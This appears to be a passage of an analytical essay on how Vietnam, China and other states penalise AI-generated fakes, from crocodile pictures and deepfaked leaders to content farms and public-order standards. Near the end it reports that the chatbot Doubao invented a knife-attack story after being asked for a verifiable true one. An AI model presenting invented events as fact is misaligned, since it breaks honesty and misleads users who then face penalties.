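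Other jokers have been treated quite differently. Hanoi police questioned and warned a 21-year-old over an AI image of someone fainting at a petrol station, posted with a line about fuel prices, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Hanoi police warn man for posting AI-generated image of fainting incident* (2026). In Dân trí's *Người đàn ông dùng AI chế ảnh* (2026), a man admits at a police station that he used AI to show himself being arrested by a policewoman at a border gate. VnExpress' *Lĩnh án tù vì dùng AI ghép ảnh cá sấu* (2026) reports that a Singapore court sentenced a man to five weeks in jail for an AI crocodile picture that set off a search. So punishing people who trigger searches is not unique to authoritarian states. But after two similar searches in Vietnam, a month apart, a man who had made the picture apparently received no penalty, while a woman was apparently fined over a picture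 she hadn't made.

### Popping rice

In May 2026 police in a Hanoi commune fined N.H.D., a man aged 47, VND 7.5 million for a Facebook post claiming that rice left to dry outdoors had popped in the heat. Nothing confirms that he used AI, although press coverage sometimes groups the case with AI fakes. Dinh Hieu reports for VietNamNet that he combined an image from social media with his own photograph. Minh Duy and Danh Trong (2026), in *Hanoi man fined $285 for fake ‘puffed rice’ post on Facebook*, likewise say that he edited images from the internet. Nhat Lan (2026), in *Filter the truth*, quotes second-hand a lecturer at Hanoi University of Science and Technology who thought the photo most likely came from AI or digital manipulation, which could include ordinary photo editing.

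The offence is the same whatever tool he used. He presented the scene as real and admitted that it misled readers, so this was a knowing falsehood, not fiction or a mistake. It was also nearly harmless. The charge was damage to the reputation of organisations and individuals, but neither news report identifies anyone whose reputation suffered.

### An error that a machine made

In February 2025 several Chinese self-published accounts claimed, citing the national census, that 5.2% of people born in the 1980s had died by 2024. A Shanghai fact-checking platform pointed out that the census was from 2020, so it couldn't give a figure for 2024. State television said the number probably came from an "AI computation error". Police traced the rumour to three people and detained them. Six others who had passed it on received warnings, as Sixth Tone reports.

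If state television was right, a chatbot produced the number, but the three people still chose to publish it as a census finding. That is fabrication if they knew the census contained no such number. If the chatbot also supplied the source and they believed it, they were careless, which is a much smaller fault.

The internet regulator's comment suggests carelessness, since it warned that users who rely on AI results without checking them risk amplifying falsehoods. Yet the regulator published the case alongside two in which companies had used AI to invent stories to attract traffic, as if all three were the same. Police could probably have told carelessness from deliberate invention by reading the chat records, since a careless user might ask how many people had died while a fabricator would ask for a shocking article, but no such records have become public.

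Police detained the three before the 2026 revision added the word "deliberately", so a similar detention should now require proof that the poster knew the content was false. The punishment of the Sichuan woman who had believed her chatbot suggests that officers aren't yet fully applying the change.

### "Only partly true"

Vietnam's Decree 328 also counts harmful information as fake if it is "only partly true". The Vietnamese phrase, in the Government of Vietnam's *Quy định phòng, chống tin giả, tin sai sự thật* (2026), is "có một phần sự thật", literally "has a part of truth". This is arguably wider than the English, since an accurate account that leaves something out also has a part of the truth.

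Suppose a local news site correctly reports that a warehouse fire injured four workers, but says the fire service took 40 minutes to arrive when it took 25. The report is only partly true and harms the fire service's reputation, so it meets the definition. Officials could label the whole report fake news, including the accurate account of the injuries.

Now suppose that the 40 minutes is correct and the mistake is in the number of injured, which was three. The report is still only partly true and harms the fire service's reputation, although the harm now comes from the true part. The definition does not require the false detail to cause the harm. Read literally, it lets an agency that has performed badly use a trivial mistake to discredit an otherwise accurate complaint.

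Mistakes of this size are common. Xinhua's *Vietnam to fine social media users for spreading fake news* (2026) gives the fines for organisations as those for individuals, a common error. OECD's *AI-Generated Crocodile Image Causes Public Disruption and Fine in An Giang* (2026), another machine-written summary, says that the fined woman made the picture, but her daughter did. Xinhua's error probably infringes nobody's interests, but the OECD summary wrongly accuses an identifiable woman, which might infringe hers.

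The drafters had a reason for the phrase, since many effective falsehoods contain something real, and a rule limited to wholly false information would let people escape it by adding one true sentence. VTV's *Department A05 warns against fake news* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity department of the Ministry of Public Security warned about a video of a real 2019 crash in China presented as happening in Ho Chi Minh City. In one of the Chinese regulator's cases, a group turned Guangzhou's real limits on electric bicycles into a false story that the city would ban food delivery.

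Other definitions address this by including a test of purpose. A 2024 training text from Bình Phước province, in southern Vietnam, quotes a European Union definition that covers misleading information made for economic gain or to deceive the public. It also quotes Malaysia's 2018 law, which covered "wholly or partly" false information and is closer to Vietnam's definition. Decree 328 could still cover the crash video and avoid most of the risk if it required the false part to be material and to cause the harm.

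Opinions raise a further difficulty because they can't be wrong in the way a date can. In July 2026 Vietnamese officials sanctioned a publisher over a book containing what they called false information, including inaccurate "assessments" of historical figures, according to Việt Nam News' *Media outlets, publisher sanctioned over book containing false information* (2026). The case didn't involve AI, but the same approach would treat an unflattering AI portrait of a historical leader as a false statement.

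### True content without a label

A missing label doesn't make content false. During the Middle East war in March 2026, people used AI to sharpen photographs of real events. Experts quoted in Thairath's *Experts Warn AI-Altered Images of Middle East War Could Distort Facts* (2026) worried that the results looked more intense than the originals and would undermine trust in genuine news. That is a good reason to require a label, but the images still showed events that happened.

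Vietnam's rule for the press handles this fairly well. Since July 2026, news organisations have had to label AI content only if it could mislead people about whether events or persons are authentic (Tuoi Tre News, *Vietnam requires media to label potentially misleading AI-generated content from July*, 2026). China requires everyone who posts synthetic content to declare it, whether or not it is misleading. That is simpler to check, but people break the rule even when their unlabelled pictures fool nobody. A small penalty for failing to declare the content may be justified in those cases, as long as officials don't record the offence as spreading a rumour.

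### Whether a clear label should be a defence

Someone who labels a video as AI-generated has told viewers not to take it as a recording. Making the label a defence would let storytellers know in advance that they are safe and give them a strong reason to label. Vietnam's Decree 330 recognises no such defence, and under it a label may be taken as an admission of fabricating content.

One objection is that a label describes how someone made the content, while the lie may be in the caption. A man could accurately label a picture of a collapsed bridge as AI-generated and still falsely claim that it shows what happened this morning. Labels also do little to help someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake, or a viewer who scrolls past a small notice.

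The more serious problem is that labels can be removed. In early 2025 an Instagram page, bestonly.ai, posted two AI videos of an earthquake with the generating tool's watermark in the corner. After the real earthquake in Myanmar and Thailand that March, someone cropped out the watermark and published the videos as footage of the disaster. When viewers objected, the publisher insisted that AI had not made them, according to the Philippine fact-checkers at Vera Files.

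But that is a reason to punish the person who cropped the watermark, who plainly knew what they were doing. Both Vietnam's AI Law and China's labelling measures already forbid removing labels. Refusing the original maker a defence would punish someone who had labelled the image honestly. It might be fair to expect more of people who make realistic disaster scenes, such as a watermark across the middle of the picture, because they can foresee that others will repost it.

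The defence should therefore cover only false-information offences, not claims about the use of someone's face. It should apply when the maker's own label was easy to see and nothing in the caption presented the scene as real. Chinese defendants can already argue something similar, because it is hard to claim that someone who visibly labels a clip is deliberately spreading a rumour. The argument is weaker in Vietnam, where the fines don't depend on intent.

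## Harm to the reputation of persons, companies, landmarks and the state

An AI label does little for someone whose face a stranger has put into a video. Such people have the best claim to protection under these laws. Companies, police forces and landmarks, which governments also protect, usually have a weaker claim.

### People impersonated without consent

In Đồng Nai province, in southern Vietnam, a male student used AI to make fake sensitive images of a female classmate after a personal conflict, and the images spread on social media. She suffered psychological and reputational harm, and police intervened, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Sensitive Images Cause Harm Among Students in Đồng Nai* (2026). The victim is an identifiable person who had not agreed to the images, and hardly anyone would object to a law that helps her. She can complain to the police or choose to have her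 school handle it.

Fake celebrity adverts harm buyers as well as celebrities. Deepfakes of the Vietnamese stars Hồ Ngọc Hà and Ngô Thanh Vân misled people into buying dubious products, according to OECD's *Vietnamese Celebrities Targeted by AI Deepfake Scams* (2025). OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Celebrity Impersonation and Scams in Vietnam* (2026) reports that the director Lý Hải and his wife later warned the public about fake video and audio of themselves, which deceived older viewers in particular. The star loses some standing, but the viewer who pays for a useless product probably loses more, so a penalty based only on the star's reputation understates the harm.

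Chinese regulators have sometimes imposed fines closer to the right amount. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, banned more than 1,000 accounts that had used AI to impersonate the supermarket founder Yu Donglai for marketing. OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025) reports that regulators in the city of Quanzhou fined one company 150,000 yuan (about US$21,000) and confiscated its gains. At the time, police could fine someone at most 500 yuan for spreading a rumour. The problem extends far beyond Yu, and in December 2026 China's broadcasting regulator said it had removed 42,000 videos that used people's faces or voices without permission, according to Landymore's *China Declares War on AI Slop, Deletes a Year’s Worth of Microdramas* (2026).

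In May 2026, police in the city of Datong detained an online seller surnamed Xing for using another person's identity for fraudulent purposes, as Global Times' *Man detained for using AI-generated image of KMT chairwoman Cheng* (2026) reports. Xing had used an AI tool to write sales scripts and make an avatar of Cheng Li-wun, who chairs the Kuomintang, Taiwan's main opposition party. He then ran livestreams in which the avatar promoted products, hoping to profit from the attention Cheng drew by visiting mainland China from 7 to 12 April. The content was advertising, and nothing in the police notice suggests that he said anything about Taiwan or her party.

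That is a reasonable charge, and a private individual could expect the same protection. Oddly, though, police found the livestreams during routine online inspections, and there is no sign that Cheng complained. It is also odd that police said the livestreams had met with "public skepticism" and "seriously disrupted online order". Sceptical viewers are less likely to have been fooled, so their scepticism is poor evidence of fraud. Better evidence would be what buyers paid and whether they thought Cheng endorsed the goods, but the notice includes neither.

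### Carmakers and their critics

A false story about a company can lose it orders and put its workers out of a job. In March 2026 Shanghai police announced that two men, Liang and Guo, had used AI "rewriting" tools to produce more than 700,000 false items about carmakers, many claiming that sales were falling. They made over 80,000 yuan (about US$12,000), according to Internet Info Agency (2026). They ran more than 4,000 accounts from five computers and three virtual servers, and the tools could produce over 100 articles in five minutes. According to a fuller Internet Info Agency account in April, Xiaomi, NIO and Volvo had all reported the rumours to police.

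The articles drew 80 million views in total, about 114 each, and earned roughly a tenth of a yuan apiece. Almost none of them can have hurt a carmaker on its own. The damage came from the number of accounts, because a reader who saw the same claim in a dozen places would think a dozen writers had noticed falling sales. This kind of deception hardly existed before AI made rewriting almost free, and the older defamation offence, with its threshold of 500 reposts for a particular post, is poorly suited to it.

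Police suspected Liang and Guo of a different offence, "illegal business operations". OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests* (2026) describes them as charged with it, but in the April account they are only under suspicion and the investigation is continuing. The 2013 judicial interpretation allows this charge when an individual gains at least 20,000 yuan by knowingly publishing false information as a paid service. Liang and Guo earned four times that amount. It is less clear whether income from web traffic counts as payment for a service, which may be why police were also looking for companies that might have paid them.

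There is reason for caution about the figure of 700,000 false items. Mothership (2025) reported that in an earlier case in Yantai, Shandong province, police spent four months reviewing some 3,000 articles about Xiaomi, Huawei and Li Auto before arresting 12 people. At that pace, checking 700,000 would take nearly 80 years. Shanghai police presumably sampled the articles and inferred the rest from how the men worked, which is sensible for convicting a content farm but doesn't show that every article was false. Their totals for the year to late March also don't match the case, because they reported removing 4,600 false items about companies and suspending 270 accounts, far fewer than these two men alone had produced and run.

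Companies can also sue. NIO plans a civil claim over the Shanghai articles, and courts have already ordered several other account owners to apologise and pay damages, according to Internet Info Agency's *Over 4,000 Self-Media Accounts Smear NIO; Mastermind Arrested* (2026). One group had mass-published defamatory posts through coordinated accounts, much as Liang and Guo did. Another defendant had "maliciously interpreted" NIO's financial reports. That description is worrying, because investors need people who read such reports with hostility, and an interpretation can be unfair without being false. In a civil case, the court can at least hear the blogger explain how he reached his interpretation. In the police cases, the public learns of the company's complaint at the same time as it is told that the suspects have confessed.

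### Pictures of police officers

When police act to protect their own reputation, the same institution is victim, investigator and often judge. In China, for example, AI adverts showed interviews with people in police uniform. According to Global Times, the Ministry of Public Security objected to the unauthorised use of officers' public image and said it had seriously undermined the credibility of the police.

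It is reasonable to punish adverts that use fake officers because they deceive customers, who trust a product more if an officer seems to recommend it. China already penalises people who pose as officials to deceive others. The separate ground of harm to credibility matters only where nobody was deceived, as with a comedy sketch about a lazy policeman.

In the summer of 2025, social media users in Vietnam posted AI pictures of themselves in fashionable clothes beside a supercar, with a traffic policeman writing them a ticket. VietNamNet reported that most of the pictures were labelled as AI and meant as jokes. But the lawyer Dang Van Cuong told the site that they broke the Cybersecurity Law and could lead to a fine or, in serious cases, prosecution. He argued that they trivialised the police, and pointed to disrespectful remarks about officers in the comments. If those comments are the evidence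 of harm, the person who made the picture is liable for what strangers wrote under it.

Another lawyer at the same firm, Tran Thi Thanh Lam, gave Lao Dong a milder answer. She said that pictures made for fun did not break the law if they had no commercial purpose, false information or insult. One man who had joined the trend deleted his picture and apologised once he heard it might be illegal. Le Phuong Thao, a fitness pageant runner-up, left hers up for at least four days despite heavy criticism. In *How can runner-up Le Phuong Thao be punished for editing photos*, Đông Du and Huyền Chi cite a law lecturer who suggested that such pictures could attract the fine for insulting agencies and organisations, but they report no penalty.

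The only person in these accounts who clearly suffered was a mother in Hanoi who saw her child's picture, believed it and panicked until she learned it was fake. Her case is an argument for a more visible label. The pictures show an officer fining a rich driver, which is arguably good publicity for the police.

### A lake, a festival gate and a mansion

Hanoi police fined a 50-year-old man over the giant python video, which he had made on his phone to get views and likes. He titled it "Here comes the descendant of Lac Long Quan". In the national creation myth, Lac Long Quan is a dragon king who had 100 children with a mountain fairy, and Vietnamese people traditionally call themselves his descendants. The title reads like a joke about a man claiming his inheritance, but police said he had distorted the significance of one of the city's most sacred sites, as Minh Nga reported.

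It is hard to say who was harmed. Any viewers who believed there was a huge snake in the middle of Hanoi might have been frightened, but police emphasised damage to the image of historic landmarks. If nobody believed it, the charge of false information makes little sense. That leaves an offence against the reverence that many Hanoi residents may sincerely feel for the place. Since a lake cannot file a complaint, police have to decide what its reputation is and when someone has damaged it.

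A few weeks later, Da Nang police fined a 64-year-old man, D.D.H., VND 7.5 million for posting an AI-edited picture to his roughly 14,000 Facebook followers. The picture, of the entrance gate to a Tet (lunar new year) festival at the Youth Culture House in Ho Chi Minh City, showed a horse, the zodiac animal of the coming year, in a skirt and women's shoes. Doan Cuong and Dong Nguyen (2026), in *Da Nang man fined for posting false AI-generated image*, report that the police's Internal Political Security Division found the post on 3 February and summoned him. The division said the image was inappropriate and misleading, and had affected the "cultural and artistic image of a public space".

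The claim of reputational harm is somewhat stronger here than in the python case. Anyone who took the picture for the real gate would have thought the festival's organisers tasteless, so they could have objected to a false account of their work. But the report mentions no complaint from the Youth Culture House. Instead, a political security police unit some 600 km away acted, whereas the cybercrime police handled the python case. The evidence of harm is the police's own statement that many people had expressed outrage. Even if they had, the organisers could probably have settled the matter by issuing a correction with a photograph of the real gate.

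A case without AI shows more clearly that police are protecting the reputation of landmarks. In April 2025 police in Bac Lieu province, in the Mekong Delta, fined a TikToker the same VND 7.5 million after he told viewers there was "really nothing to see" at a local heritage mansion and that they would do better at the zoo. He also complained that he had paid VND 45,000 for a ticket he had seen advertised online for 30,000. According to Tran Tuyen, the charge was posting false and offensive content that damaged the site's reputation. His view of the mansion was an opinion, which can't be proved true or false, while his complaint about the price could be checked and, if accurate, was useful to other visitors. Vietnamese police were therefore already punishing disrespect for landmarks as falsehood, and their argument is more persuasive when applied to AI images because those really are fabricated.

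### China's campaign over the classics

China's broadcasting regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration, extends the idea to characters in novels. When AI clips first showed the Monkey King on a motorcycle and the ancient strategist Zhuge Liang eating a durian in mid-battle, the government called them a "desecration" of cultural heritage, according to Sixth Tone. From 1 January 2026 the regulator ran a month-long campaign against altered versions of television dramas based on the four great classical novels, on revolutionary history and on heroes and role models. According to CGTN's *China launches campaign to curb abusive use of AI-altered videos* (2025), the targets included videos that depart seriously from a work's "original spirit", so a video can break the rule without deceiving anybody.

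Platforms removed more than 23,000 videos and penalised over 100 accounts in that month. By the end of March the total was nearly 29,000 videos, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026), so removals seem to have slowed to about 3,000 a month. In the autumn a craze began for videos that paired the Monkey King romantically with Lin Daiyu, the heroine of *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Related topics drew over five billion views, and platforms removed nearly 13,000 altered videos in September alone, as Yunnan Daily's *AI魔改西游记红楼梦人物婚恋关联视频被下架* (2026) reports. The platform Kuaishou listed improper romantic links between characters among its reasons for removing videos. On 28 November the regulator publicised more cases, including altered scenes from *Water Margin* that Tencent had dealt with, according to Cover News's *多平台处置AI魔改红楼梦等影视内容* (2026).

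The copyright holders do have a legitimate complaint, because the creators used footage from 1980s television series that is still protected. In *Chinese platforms remove viral AI videos pairing Monkey King and Lin Daiyu* (Chen, 2026), the lawyer Wu Xiaolin argues that making such footage the main body of a video generally infringes copyright. He adds that the author's right of integrity, which forbids distorting a work, separately protects the novels' characters. That right never expires under Chinese law, and the copyright authority enforces it if an author has no heirs. Even on this theory, the state would be complaining on behalf of a writer who died in the 18th century, and the copyright authority should make the complaint, not the broadcasting regulator.

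Chen also quotes scholars who defend the videos. Wang Xianhua, a dean at a Shanghai university, points out that the classics have survived because each generation adapted them for opera and film. A state newspaper printed this within a week of the removals, which suggests that the question is open in China.

Revolutionary heroes are a harder case because many were real people whose living relatives could reasonably be hurt by a vulgar deepfake. A law that let those relatives complain would be easy to defend. The regulator's totals combine heroes with fictional characters, so it is unclear how many of the removed videos showed real people.

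### Words put in leaders' mouths

Vietnam has more serious examples to support its case for protecting leaders. In 2025 a TikTok channel known as P.T., with tens of thousands of followers, posted AI clips that copied the faces and voices of senior state leaders. In one, two leaders appeared to discuss a BMW crash in Hanoi, and in another, the cause of a fatal fire in a Ho Chi Minh City apartment block. The videos drew hundreds of thousands of views, according to SGGP, a newspaper owned by the city's Communist Party committee.

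A leader faked in this way has the same complaint as Cheng or Lý Hải. Viewers have one too, because people need to know what their leaders actually said about a fire. Vietnam's Penal Code offences of insult and slander protect the leader as a person, but SGGP's legal expert also listed "abusing democratic freedoms", which protects the interests of the State. The academic whom the newspaper interviewed worried mostly about the government, warning of eroded trust in the State and of a "color revolution", meaning mass protests that bring down a regime.

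Penalties may not reach many of the people responsible. The Ministry of Public Security reported that over 60% of the channels spreading disinformation in 2023 operated from abroad. Domestic jokers are much easier to find, so a law aimed at foreign propagandists will mostly be used in cases like that of the horse in a skirt.

### Trust as a public good

Governments have a better argument for protecting institutions than most of these cases suggest. In *Artificial intelligence fuels disinformation targeting Vietnam* (2026), the state broadcaster VOV says that faked images and quotations of leaders damage public trust and institutional credibility. Such trust is a public good, because everybody benefits from it whether or not they helped to build it. If people believe official flood warnings, they leave in time, and the roads are clearer for everyone. A forged warning reduces that trust, so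 the next genuine warning is less effective. No single resident loses enough to sue, and the impersonated official may not care, so if the state doesn't act, probably nobody will.

The public-good argument justifies punishing forgery, but not everything that lowers trust, because trust is only useful where an institution deserves it. If staff at a land office take bribes, residents are better off distrusting them, and a rule against damaging the office's reputation keeps them from finding out. The argument only supports rules that distinguish forgeries from unwelcome opinions, which Vietnam's fines for harming an agency's reputation don't do.

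VOV's example also suggests that governments have other ways to defend themselves. Fabricated posts used old footage with AI-added flags to claim that Vietnam was sending military supplies to Iran. The foreign ministry denied it, and VOV reports that the denial helped counter the claims. Agencies have spokespeople and state television, which the schoolgirl in Đồng Nai does not.

### Whether a state has a reputation to protect

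The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 34 (2011) interprets the right to free expression in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Vietnam is a party to the covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it. The covenant lets states limit speech to protect the "reputations of others", and paragraph 28 of the comment defines "others" as persons, individually or as members of a community. On that reading, this ground does not cover the reputation of a ministry or of a landmark such as a lake.

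In paragraph 38, the committee expresses concern about laws against disrespect for authority, flags and symbols, and adds that states should not prohibit "criticism of institutions, such as the army or the administration". Political leaders keep some protection as individuals, but insulting one is not enough to justify a penalty. Under paragraph 47, defamation laws should allow truth as a defence and should not apply to statements that cannot be verified, an exemption that would have covered the TikToker's opinion of the mansion.

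Vietnamese law rests on a different view. Anh Huy's *Banning the use of AI to forge videos, images, and voices* summarises the new Cybersecurity Law as protecting the legitimate interests of agencies and organisations as well as individuals. The committee's general comments aren't binding, and a government may limit speech on other grounds, such as public order. But paragraph 35 requires a state that does so to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, which nobody tried to do for the python.

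English judges reached a similar position without relying on the covenant. In September 1989 the Sunday Times published articles about Derbyshire County Council's pension fund and its deals with a media tycoon. The council sued for libel, saying the paper had brought it into "public scandal, odium and contempt", as The Independent reported. In *Derbyshire County Council v. Times Newspapers Ltd* (1993), the House of Lords ruled unanimously that a local authority could not sue over words about its "governmental and administrative functions". A right to sue would have had a "chill factor" on free speech, according to the case summary *Derbyshire County Council v Times Newspapers Ltd and Others*. Lord Keith quoted an American judgment on how a despotic or corrupt government can stifle opposition more easily with civil suits than with prosecutions. Fines are even easier to use for this purpose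 when a commune police chief can impose them without going to court.

Under the ruling, a manager of a public body can still sue if the words harm his private reputation and don't concern only his official duties, as the law firm Bevan Brittan explains. The same firm later advised Rutland County Council that the Localism Act 2011 had given councils back the right to sue, but a minister told peers that the courts would still not allow it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts will still say councils cannot bring defamation actions, claims minister*. In a 2012 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, one peer objected that a complete bar on such claims would put schools at an unreasonable disadvantage. The worry is fair, because a small school can lose its pupils over a false story and can't respond on national television.

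Part of the reasoning in Derbyshire is that voters need to be able to criticise the people they elect. This seems to apply strongly in Vietnam and China too, because people there can't vote the government out and public criticism is one of the few checks left.

Under both the committee's view and the English one, a state can still act against deepfakes, because the leaders in the TikTok clips could complain as individuals about words they never said. But some fabrications have nothing to do with reputation. SGGP describes another channel that built an audience with ordinary legal information and then falsely announced that the Party had approved a same-sex marriage law. Tens of thousands of people liked its false videos, and many believed them. The announcement defamed nobody, so a case for punishing it would have to rest on what people did because they believed it.

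## Harm to public order and how it is proved

When a falsehood defames nobody, as with the invented marriage law, governments must justify punishing it by harm to public order. That justification is most convincing for invented disasters, accidents and crimes, because people may act on them.

Officials argue, roughly, that a fabricated disaster spreads faster than any correction, frightens people and sends rescuers to the wrong place. They also argue that AI lets anybody produce such content in bulk at little cost, that many do so for advertising money, and that only quick penalties will stop them. Officials rarely make the whole argument in one place, but parts of it recur in their notices. Jiang reported that in June 2026 the internet regulator in Shanxi province described AI rumours as having "high realism, fast dissemination and strong misleading effects". In Yang (2025), *Police target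 rumors in cyberspace*, Chinese police say that even seemingly trivial rumours can cause panic.

### Whether corrections come too late

In 2023 a man surnamed Hong used ChatGPT to write a news story about a fictional train crash that killed nine construction workers in Gansu province. *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story* (Hamilton, 2023) reports that 21 accounts, all owned by one media company in southern China, posted the story within a short period, and that it had about 15,000 views by the time Gansu officials realised it was false. Police raided Hong's home and took "criminal coercive measures" against him, their term for temporary limits on a suspect's freedom. It was one of the first enforcement actions under the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

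The story did have a head start, since officials can rebut a report only after finding and checking it. But 15,000 views is not many in a province of about 25 million people, and Hamilton gives no figure for the denial's audience, so we can't tell from this case which reached more people. The platform could also have noticed that 21 accounts with one owner were posting the same story, without having to check whether it was true.

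A food scandal at a school in Chengdu gives better evidence on timing. Posts about it began to spread on 13 March 2019, and officials rebutted them four days later, on the morning of 17 March (Zhang and Gao 2025, *Wedging and Chilling*). Sharing fell by almost half when the rebuttal came out, so a correction can work quickly once issued. Most of the delay comes from checking the facts, which penalties don't speed up.

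### Frightened people and diverted rescuers

The crocodile picture that a teenager in An Giang made for her family in June 2026 shows how much work one false report can cause. Her mother's report reached the commune's People's Committee at 9 am on 10 June. The committee sent police to verify it and asked the provincial government, the agriculture department and the regional forest protection service for help, according to Nguyên Anh. It also warned parents to keep children from swimming, fishing or playing near the water until officials declared the area safe (DTiNews' *An Giang issues warning after reports of 80kg crocodile sighting* (2026)). Police questioned households along the canal, but none knew of a crocodile. The alarm lasted 23 hours, until the daughter confessed.

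The officials were right to take it seriously, because two months earlier residents of Tay Ninh province had reported a real crocodile, about 1.5 metres long, in a canal (DTiNews' *Crocodile spotted in canal prompts warning in Tay Ninh*).

The Singapore crocodile case is similar. Ye Lin, aged 30, made the picture with Gemini and sent it to a colleague in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *A man could face a decade in prison* (2026). The resulting search at Pandan Reservoir led to a suspension of water activities there. CNA's *Man pleads guilty after AI-generated crocodile image sparks search at Pandan Reservoir* (2026) reports that he said he had made it for amusement and had not expected so much trouble. He pleaded guilty to transmitting an image he knew to be false (Chua, *5 weeks’ jail for man who used AI to create fake image*, 2026).

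These two cases are the best evidence that fabricated content diverts public services. But in both, the person who made the picture sent it privately to people they knew, and the disruption began when the authorities heard about it. The cases therefore support an offence of knowingly raising a false alarm, which China's public security law already lists separately from spreading rumours. They are weaker support for punishing false posts on social media in general.

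The Ningxia flood video is the kind of public post governments have in mind. In 2025 a person surnamed Zhou combined footage of several real disasters with some AI-generated clips and presented the result as a major flood in the Ningxia region of north-west China. The video showed collapsed houses and animals swept away, with phrases such as "massive flood today". Zhou admitted making it to gain followers, and police in Zhongning county imposed administrative detention.

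Yang's account mentions no evacuation, jammed phone line or wasted rescue trip. But the word "today" gave viewers a reason to act, and someone with elderly parents in a Ningxia village might have set out to fetch them. The case for a penalty seems reasonable, though the police could have strengthened it by saying how many viewers were in the region.

Yang also quotes Liu Deliang, a law professor in Beijing, who argues that rumours about disasters, food safety and the economy easily trigger panic. That may be true of some of these rumours, but the claim covers whole subjects, and police apply it to posts that could hardly frighten anyone. In the city of Mudanjiang, a person surnamed Yao received an administrative penalty for forwarding a false message about higher electricity bills to a work chat group, from which it spread. The message prompted "widespread public concern", but anyone worried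 about a bill could check with the supplier.

### Cheap production

AI has clearly made fabrication easier, as the Lam Dong horror channel and the Shanghai articles about carmakers show. Panic has not necessarily become more common, because readers' attention has not grown at the same rate. The average Shanghai article had far too few readers to cause mass panic. Zhou did not need AI to fake a flood, since most of that video seems to have been genuine footage with a false caption.

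The premise is more convincing when applied to checking, which is still slow and expensive. A picture that a teenager could make on her own occupied several government offices for most of a day. If a hundred people did the same, officials would either spend all their time on false alarms or start ignoring reports, including reports of real crocodiles. This harm builds up even if each picture is harmless, so it would not be visible in a single case.

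### Whether only quick penalties deter

A penalty can't stop the post it punishes. In An Giang the fine came two weeks after the confession, judging by the date of Trần's report, and a court in Singapore sentenced Ye Lin more than three months after he sent the picture. Removing or correcting a post limits the immediate harm. A penalty can only discourage other people from posting similar content, and they are probably influenced more by the chance of being caught than by how fast the police work.

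The effect of a fine also depends on how much a person earns. For the two men in Shanghai, the maximum police fine for spreading rumours would be about 1% of what they earned, so detention or confiscation of the income would matter much more. For amateurs who earn almost nothing, even a small fine is far larger than the profit, but it can deter them only if they know about it.

The claim that only penalties will work is the hardest part of the argument to defend. Platforms could stop paying accounts that post invented accidents, which would remove the financial motive without putting anyone in detention. The government could reply that large operators would move to another platform, and that people like Ye Lin never wanted money. Both points are fair, and they suggest keeping penalties for large operators and for people who knowingly cause a search, and relying on platforms for the rest.

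### Three standards of proof

Officials use "public order" for three situations that need quite different evidence.

Actual disorder means that people acted because they believed the content, for example by leaving home, emptying the shops or calling out a rescue team. Measurable risk means that facts about the post made it likely that someone would act, even if nobody did. These facts include a real, named place, a claim that the event is happening now, a realistic picture and a large audience nearby. Presumed disorder means that officials show only that the content was false, and sometimes that it concerned a sensitive subject, and assume that disorder followed.

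Police are well placed to prove actual disorder because they have the emergency call logs and the records of where officers went. Requiring that proof in every case would be unreasonable, since a government should be able to act against a fake report of a dam burst before residents start to flee. Measurable risk is therefore a sensible minimum. If the law presumes disorder, the accused can dispute only whether the content was false, and a person who posted an obviously harmless falsehood has no defence.

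| Text | Standard in the wording | Standard the reported cases seem to apply |
|---|---|---|
| China, Criminal Law, Article 291-1(2) | Actual disorder, and serious | Unclear, since police rarely describe the disorder |
| China, public security law, Article 29 | Actual disorder, on one reading | Mostly presumed |
| Vietnam, fines for panic or disruption | Actual panic, disruption or effect on order | Mixed |
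| UAE, Article 52 | Presumed from falsity, in the English translation | Presumed, even for genuine footage |
| Russia, Article 13.15 | Risk to lives or of mass disorder | Actual alarm, in the tiger case |
| Türkiye, Article 217/A | Risk to public peace | Presumed |
| Pakistan, Section 26A | Risk of fear, panic or disorder | Presumed |
| Kazakhstan, Article 274 | Risk to public order or of substantial harm | Risk, in the case of the governor's fake rally |

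The last item in China's Article 29 covers "otherwise" intentionally disturbing public order. The word "otherwise" implies that spreading a rumour is punishable only if it also disturbs public order, so a defence lawyer would argue that police must prove the disturbance. Police seem to treat spreading a rumour as itself the disturbance.

Evidence of harm varies across the Vietnamese cases. The crocodile pictures in An Giang and Tieu Can caused real searches, and commune police said the Tieu Can picture also caused public panic, according to An Nhiên. But Hanoi police warned the man who posted the petrol station picture, although Tuoi Tre News' account includes no evidence that anyone was alarmed.

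### A knife attack that never happened

Dong's case is the hardest of these for the governments' argument. Police in Shehong county, Sichuan, punished her over a chatbot's story that she posted on Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance. The post said that a drunk man had attacked people with a knife near a local pedestrian street and that a supermarket worker had disarmed him. Dong had asked Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, for a recent story of everyday bravery that was "true and based on verifiable evidence" and for an "extremely sensational" headline, but Doubao invented the story.

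Dong belonged to online groups whose members shared tips on earning money from AI writing. After nearly a year of similar posts, she had made 15 yuan, about US$2. Police concluded that she had fabricated and spread false information and disrupted public order.

Police said the post attracted public attention and caused panic, but they gave no number of views, calls or worried residents. They found the post during a routine online patrol, whereas in the Russian tiger case residents contacted the authorities themselves. If people in Shehong had believed that a man was stabbing passers-by, some would probably have called the police before the patrol found the post.

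Her income also suggests a small audience. The Shanghai articles earned about one yuan per thousand views. At that rate, 15 yuan would mean about 15,000 views for everything she posted that year, roughly as many as the Gansu train story had when officials found it. This estimate is rough because payment rates vary between platforms, and the knife story could have had many views that earned her nothing.

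The story posed some risk because it named a real street in a real county, and a parent who believed it might have kept a child at home. But in the story the attacker had already been caught, so readers had no reason to flee, and most would have come away thinking well of the supermarket worker. The risk was much smaller than in the Ningxia video. With no reported evidence of disorder, the finding seems to rest on a presumption that a false crime story disturbs public order.

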